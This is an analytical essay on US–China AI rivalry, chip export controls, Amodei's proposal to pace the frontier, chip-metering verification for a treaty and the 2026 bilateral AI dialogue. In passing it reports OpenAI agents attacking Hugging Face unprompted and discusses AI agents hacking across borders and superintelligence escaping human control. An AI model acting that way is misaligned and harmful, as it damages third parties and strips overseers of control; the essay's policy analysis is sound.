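Abiri criticizes the rhetoric of the race, not the chip controls, and the controls probably cause little of it. David Feith uses the rivalry with China to defend both strict controls and light regulation at home. David Sacks used it to argue for selling more American chips abroad. Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins" when he rejected Amodei's proposal, and Leavy (2026) sided with him in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. All of them could still have invoked the race if the controls had been lifted.

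The controls may weaken the claim that testing models would hand the race to China, because they protect part of the American advantage in compute. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the blogger Scott Alexander starts from a tenfold advantage and estimates that the rules safety advocates are asking for would reduce this advantage by perhaps 1 or 2%, to about 9.8 times. Epoch AI's figures put the advantage nearer seven times, but a 2% loss would still hardly matter. Alexander also notes that even the campaign group Pause AI mainly asks for an international pause under a treaty that China would also sign.

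### Do American companies spend their lead on caution?

Safety advocates who support the controls rely mainly on the claim that American companies will use a lead to be careful. They add that a few developers can agree more easily than many, that scarce chips give Washington something to bargain with, and that a treaty would need chips that inspectors can count.

The best evidence that someone at the front of the AI race wants to slow down is Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He gives two reasons for his change of mind: AI had begun to speed up AI research, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe and to let outside evaluators confirm that they have, but he doesn't want to halt training. He thinks "an extra year or two" before models reach critical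 abilities could greatly reduce the danger.

In the same essay, Amodei asks policymakers not to sell China advanced chips, to crack down on smuggling and to stop unauthorised distillation, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. He wants democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible", the aim that Jake Sullivan announced in 2022. According to Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026), Amodei accepts that the size of the lead limits how far democracies can slow down.

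ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six or seven months behind the US. The gap would be 13 or 14 months if Chinese developers couldn't follow American ones, for instance through distillation. By rough arithmetic, a one-year American slowdown would erase the whole lead if China kept its present pace. Even if Chinese developers lost everything they gain by following, a one-year slowdown would erase most of the lead, and a two-year slowdown would put China ahead.

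ChinaTalk's own conclusion is more hopeful. Each step up in ability takes several times more compute, which China lacks, so American companies could give up much of their compute and probably still lead. Holding back finished models for six months might reduce their lead even less, because Chinese developers would have to wait six months longer to learn from them. The delay would give the companies time for testing, but it wouldn't slow development, because their internal models would keep improving.

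In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) also thinks the United States can slow down without losing its lead, because it has about nine times China's compute and can use it to run more AI systems as researchers as models improve. The argument depends on this advantage lasting, so Parrack has to address the objection that export controls might fail. The controls therefore make it easier for American companies to be careful.

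It is much less clear that a lead makes AI companies want to be careful. By November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who get much the same access as employees, and OpenAI had promised to let them in too. Evaluators can catch a company breaking its own safety rules, but they don't slow anything down unless someone acts on what they find.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission, but he is describing his own company. His current proposal for legislation is more revealing. It includes testing requirements and speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He wouldn't need such legislation if a lead over China were enough to make rival American companies careful.

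The timing supports the same conclusion. American companies had led China for years, and Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to learn much from. He changed his mind in 2026 because of evidence of danger, and the lead only made it easier to act on that evidence.

No American rule requires companies to use the lead to spend more time on safety. Amodei welcomes a White House accord that favours similar evaluators, but Trump has refused to slow development.

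### Fewer developers, scarcer chips

Amodei's essay won support quickly because so few people run the leading companies. Alberto reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all backed it soon after it came out. But cost limits the number of leading companies more than export controls do, and a deal among American companies wouldn't bind DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai.

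Salib thinks Washington should be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a deal in which both countries slow down. The threat works only if Washington would lift the pressure once China agreed. Yet Amodei wants to coordinate with China while "holding the line on export controls", and the chip bills in the defence package would ban exports of the best chips for at least 18 months whatever China did about safety. Haydn Belfield and Cullen O'Keefe had proposed trading chips for safety rules, but Washington can't make that trade if it won't sell chips on any terms.

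Trump's approach has the opposite fault. In November he suggested that China might get Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The article mentions no safety condition.

China can apply pressure too. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that China had suspended its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but that the suspension was due to expire in late November. The Chinese Commerce Ministry had just threatened countermeasures against the new American limits on renting chips.

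### Could inspectors check a treaty?

Mark Beall, a hawk and former Defense Department official, told a House committee that the race to superintelligence "cannot be won – only survived" (Beall, 2025). He wants the United States to out-compete China commercially and militarily, but thinks a narrow deal might be possible if each side could verify that the other was complying.

Engineers can't yet offer what he needs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 proposed mechanisms by how close they are to working. Those that work today mostly observe data centers from outside. Cloud companies already record which chips a customer uses and for how long. Software can recognise AI training from its power and network use with 95% accuracy, but only in data centers whose operators cooperate. Electricity meters can reveal a large cluster, but not whether it is training AI or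 running a climate simulation.

Rivals would want proof of how much computing each chip had done. In one design, thousands of tiny circuits spread across a chip would each count down a computing allowance and block essential functions when it ran out. The circuits would take up little space, since ten thousand of them with 40,000 transistors each would need 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

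Time is an obstacle to using chip meters to verify a treaty. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the meters, and another four years to get them into enough data centers. If they started now, a treaty could rely on the meters from about 2032 at the earliest. Amodei expects the next three to five years to matter most. An earlier treaty would have to depend on inspections, power monitoring and company records. Ansari suggests simplifying the task by using the same standard as nuclear inspectors, whose equipment has to show when someone has tampered with it but doesn't have to be unbreakable.

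The controls both help and hinder this plan. As long as a few companies in friendly countries make nearly all the best chips, governments can require these companies to build in meters, and controls on chipmaking tools help prolong that period. But controls on chips can push buyers to Huawei, whose chips would fall outside the system unless Beijing agreed to meter them.

Smuggling is another obstacle to inspection. If a third of the compute in China arrived illegally, as Epoch AI estimates, its owners have good reason to hide it, and inspectors would start without a reliable count. When sales are licensed, officials at least know who bought the chips. Inspectors would also have to count the chips inside the United States, which the Chip Security Act exempts.

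### What has the US–China dialogue done?

At their Washington summit in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to open a dialogue on AI risks and a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, technology analyst Paul Triolo says one likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. He points out that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones warranted a warning. The channel therefore depends on domestic reporting rules, and talk of a race discourages rules of that kind.

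US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that American negotiators had excluded export controls related to national security from that week's trade talks, according to The Korea Times. Neither government mentioned the controls in its early summary of the summit. Kyle Chan, a Brookings researcher, found this strange because Xi had regularly raised them with Biden. He suggested that Beijing had grown used to the existing controls and more confident about its own chips.

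Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that the United States and China expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release (prepared remarks in HeadTopics, *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks*, 2026). Six days later the Commerce Department announced its limits on renting chips abroad, which took effect on the day Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. Beijing complained but didn't cancel the meeting, and it didn't mention chips in its summary of the talks.

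According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. He also said that the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported only that Xi had called for the two countries to keep AI under human control.

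The talks continued despite new controls, which is evidence that controls don't rule out cooperation. But the talks have produced only a plan to exchange warnings, a plan to compare tests and a military promise that nobody can check. None of these limits how fast either country develops AI. Chris McGuire, who helped design the 2022 controls, thinks the September results may be close to the most that current relations allow.

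Strict export controls didn't prevent the United States and China from cooperating on AI, and loosening them doesn't seem to have led to much more cooperation. In 2024, under strict controls, the two countries held their first AI dialogue, and Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In 2026, after Trump had loosened the controls, he and Xi made promises of much the same kind. Two cases under different presidents can't prove that the controls have little effect on cooperation, and neither shows what Beijing would do if Washington offered to lift them in exchange for limits on AI.

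### What would change either side's mind?

Most of the disputed claims are factual, and each side could say in advance what would count against it.

| Claim | Evidence by December 2026 | What should count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The controls make agreement with China harder | Talks survived new controls but set no limits on AI | China accepts limits on AI while the controls remain |
| The controls push China out of American reach | Chinese suppliers are taking over their home market, though they are short of memory | Chinese companies return to Nvidia in large numbers once both governments allow it |
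| The controls help to defeat safety rules at home | Opponents of such rules cite the race whether or not they favour the controls | Congress passes binding safety rules and keeps the controls |
| American companies spend a lead on caution | Outside evaluators, but no binding limits | The lead grows and companies take no more time over safety |
| Scarce chips can win safety promises | Washington hasn't offered the trade | China refuses chips offered in exchange for inspections |

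Two other questions are largely about values. One is how much worse it would be for the Chinese government to control the most powerful AI than for an American president or company to do so. The other is how much extra risk of losing control of AI is worth accepting to prevent Chinese control. Amodei writes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, which is one reason he thinks a pause would be undesirable. Someone who expects a rushed superintelligence to escape human control wherever it is built has much less reason to care who builds it first.

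Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances. Amodei answers that careful developers can build AI safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. That condition is clear, but Anthropic would judge whether it had been met.
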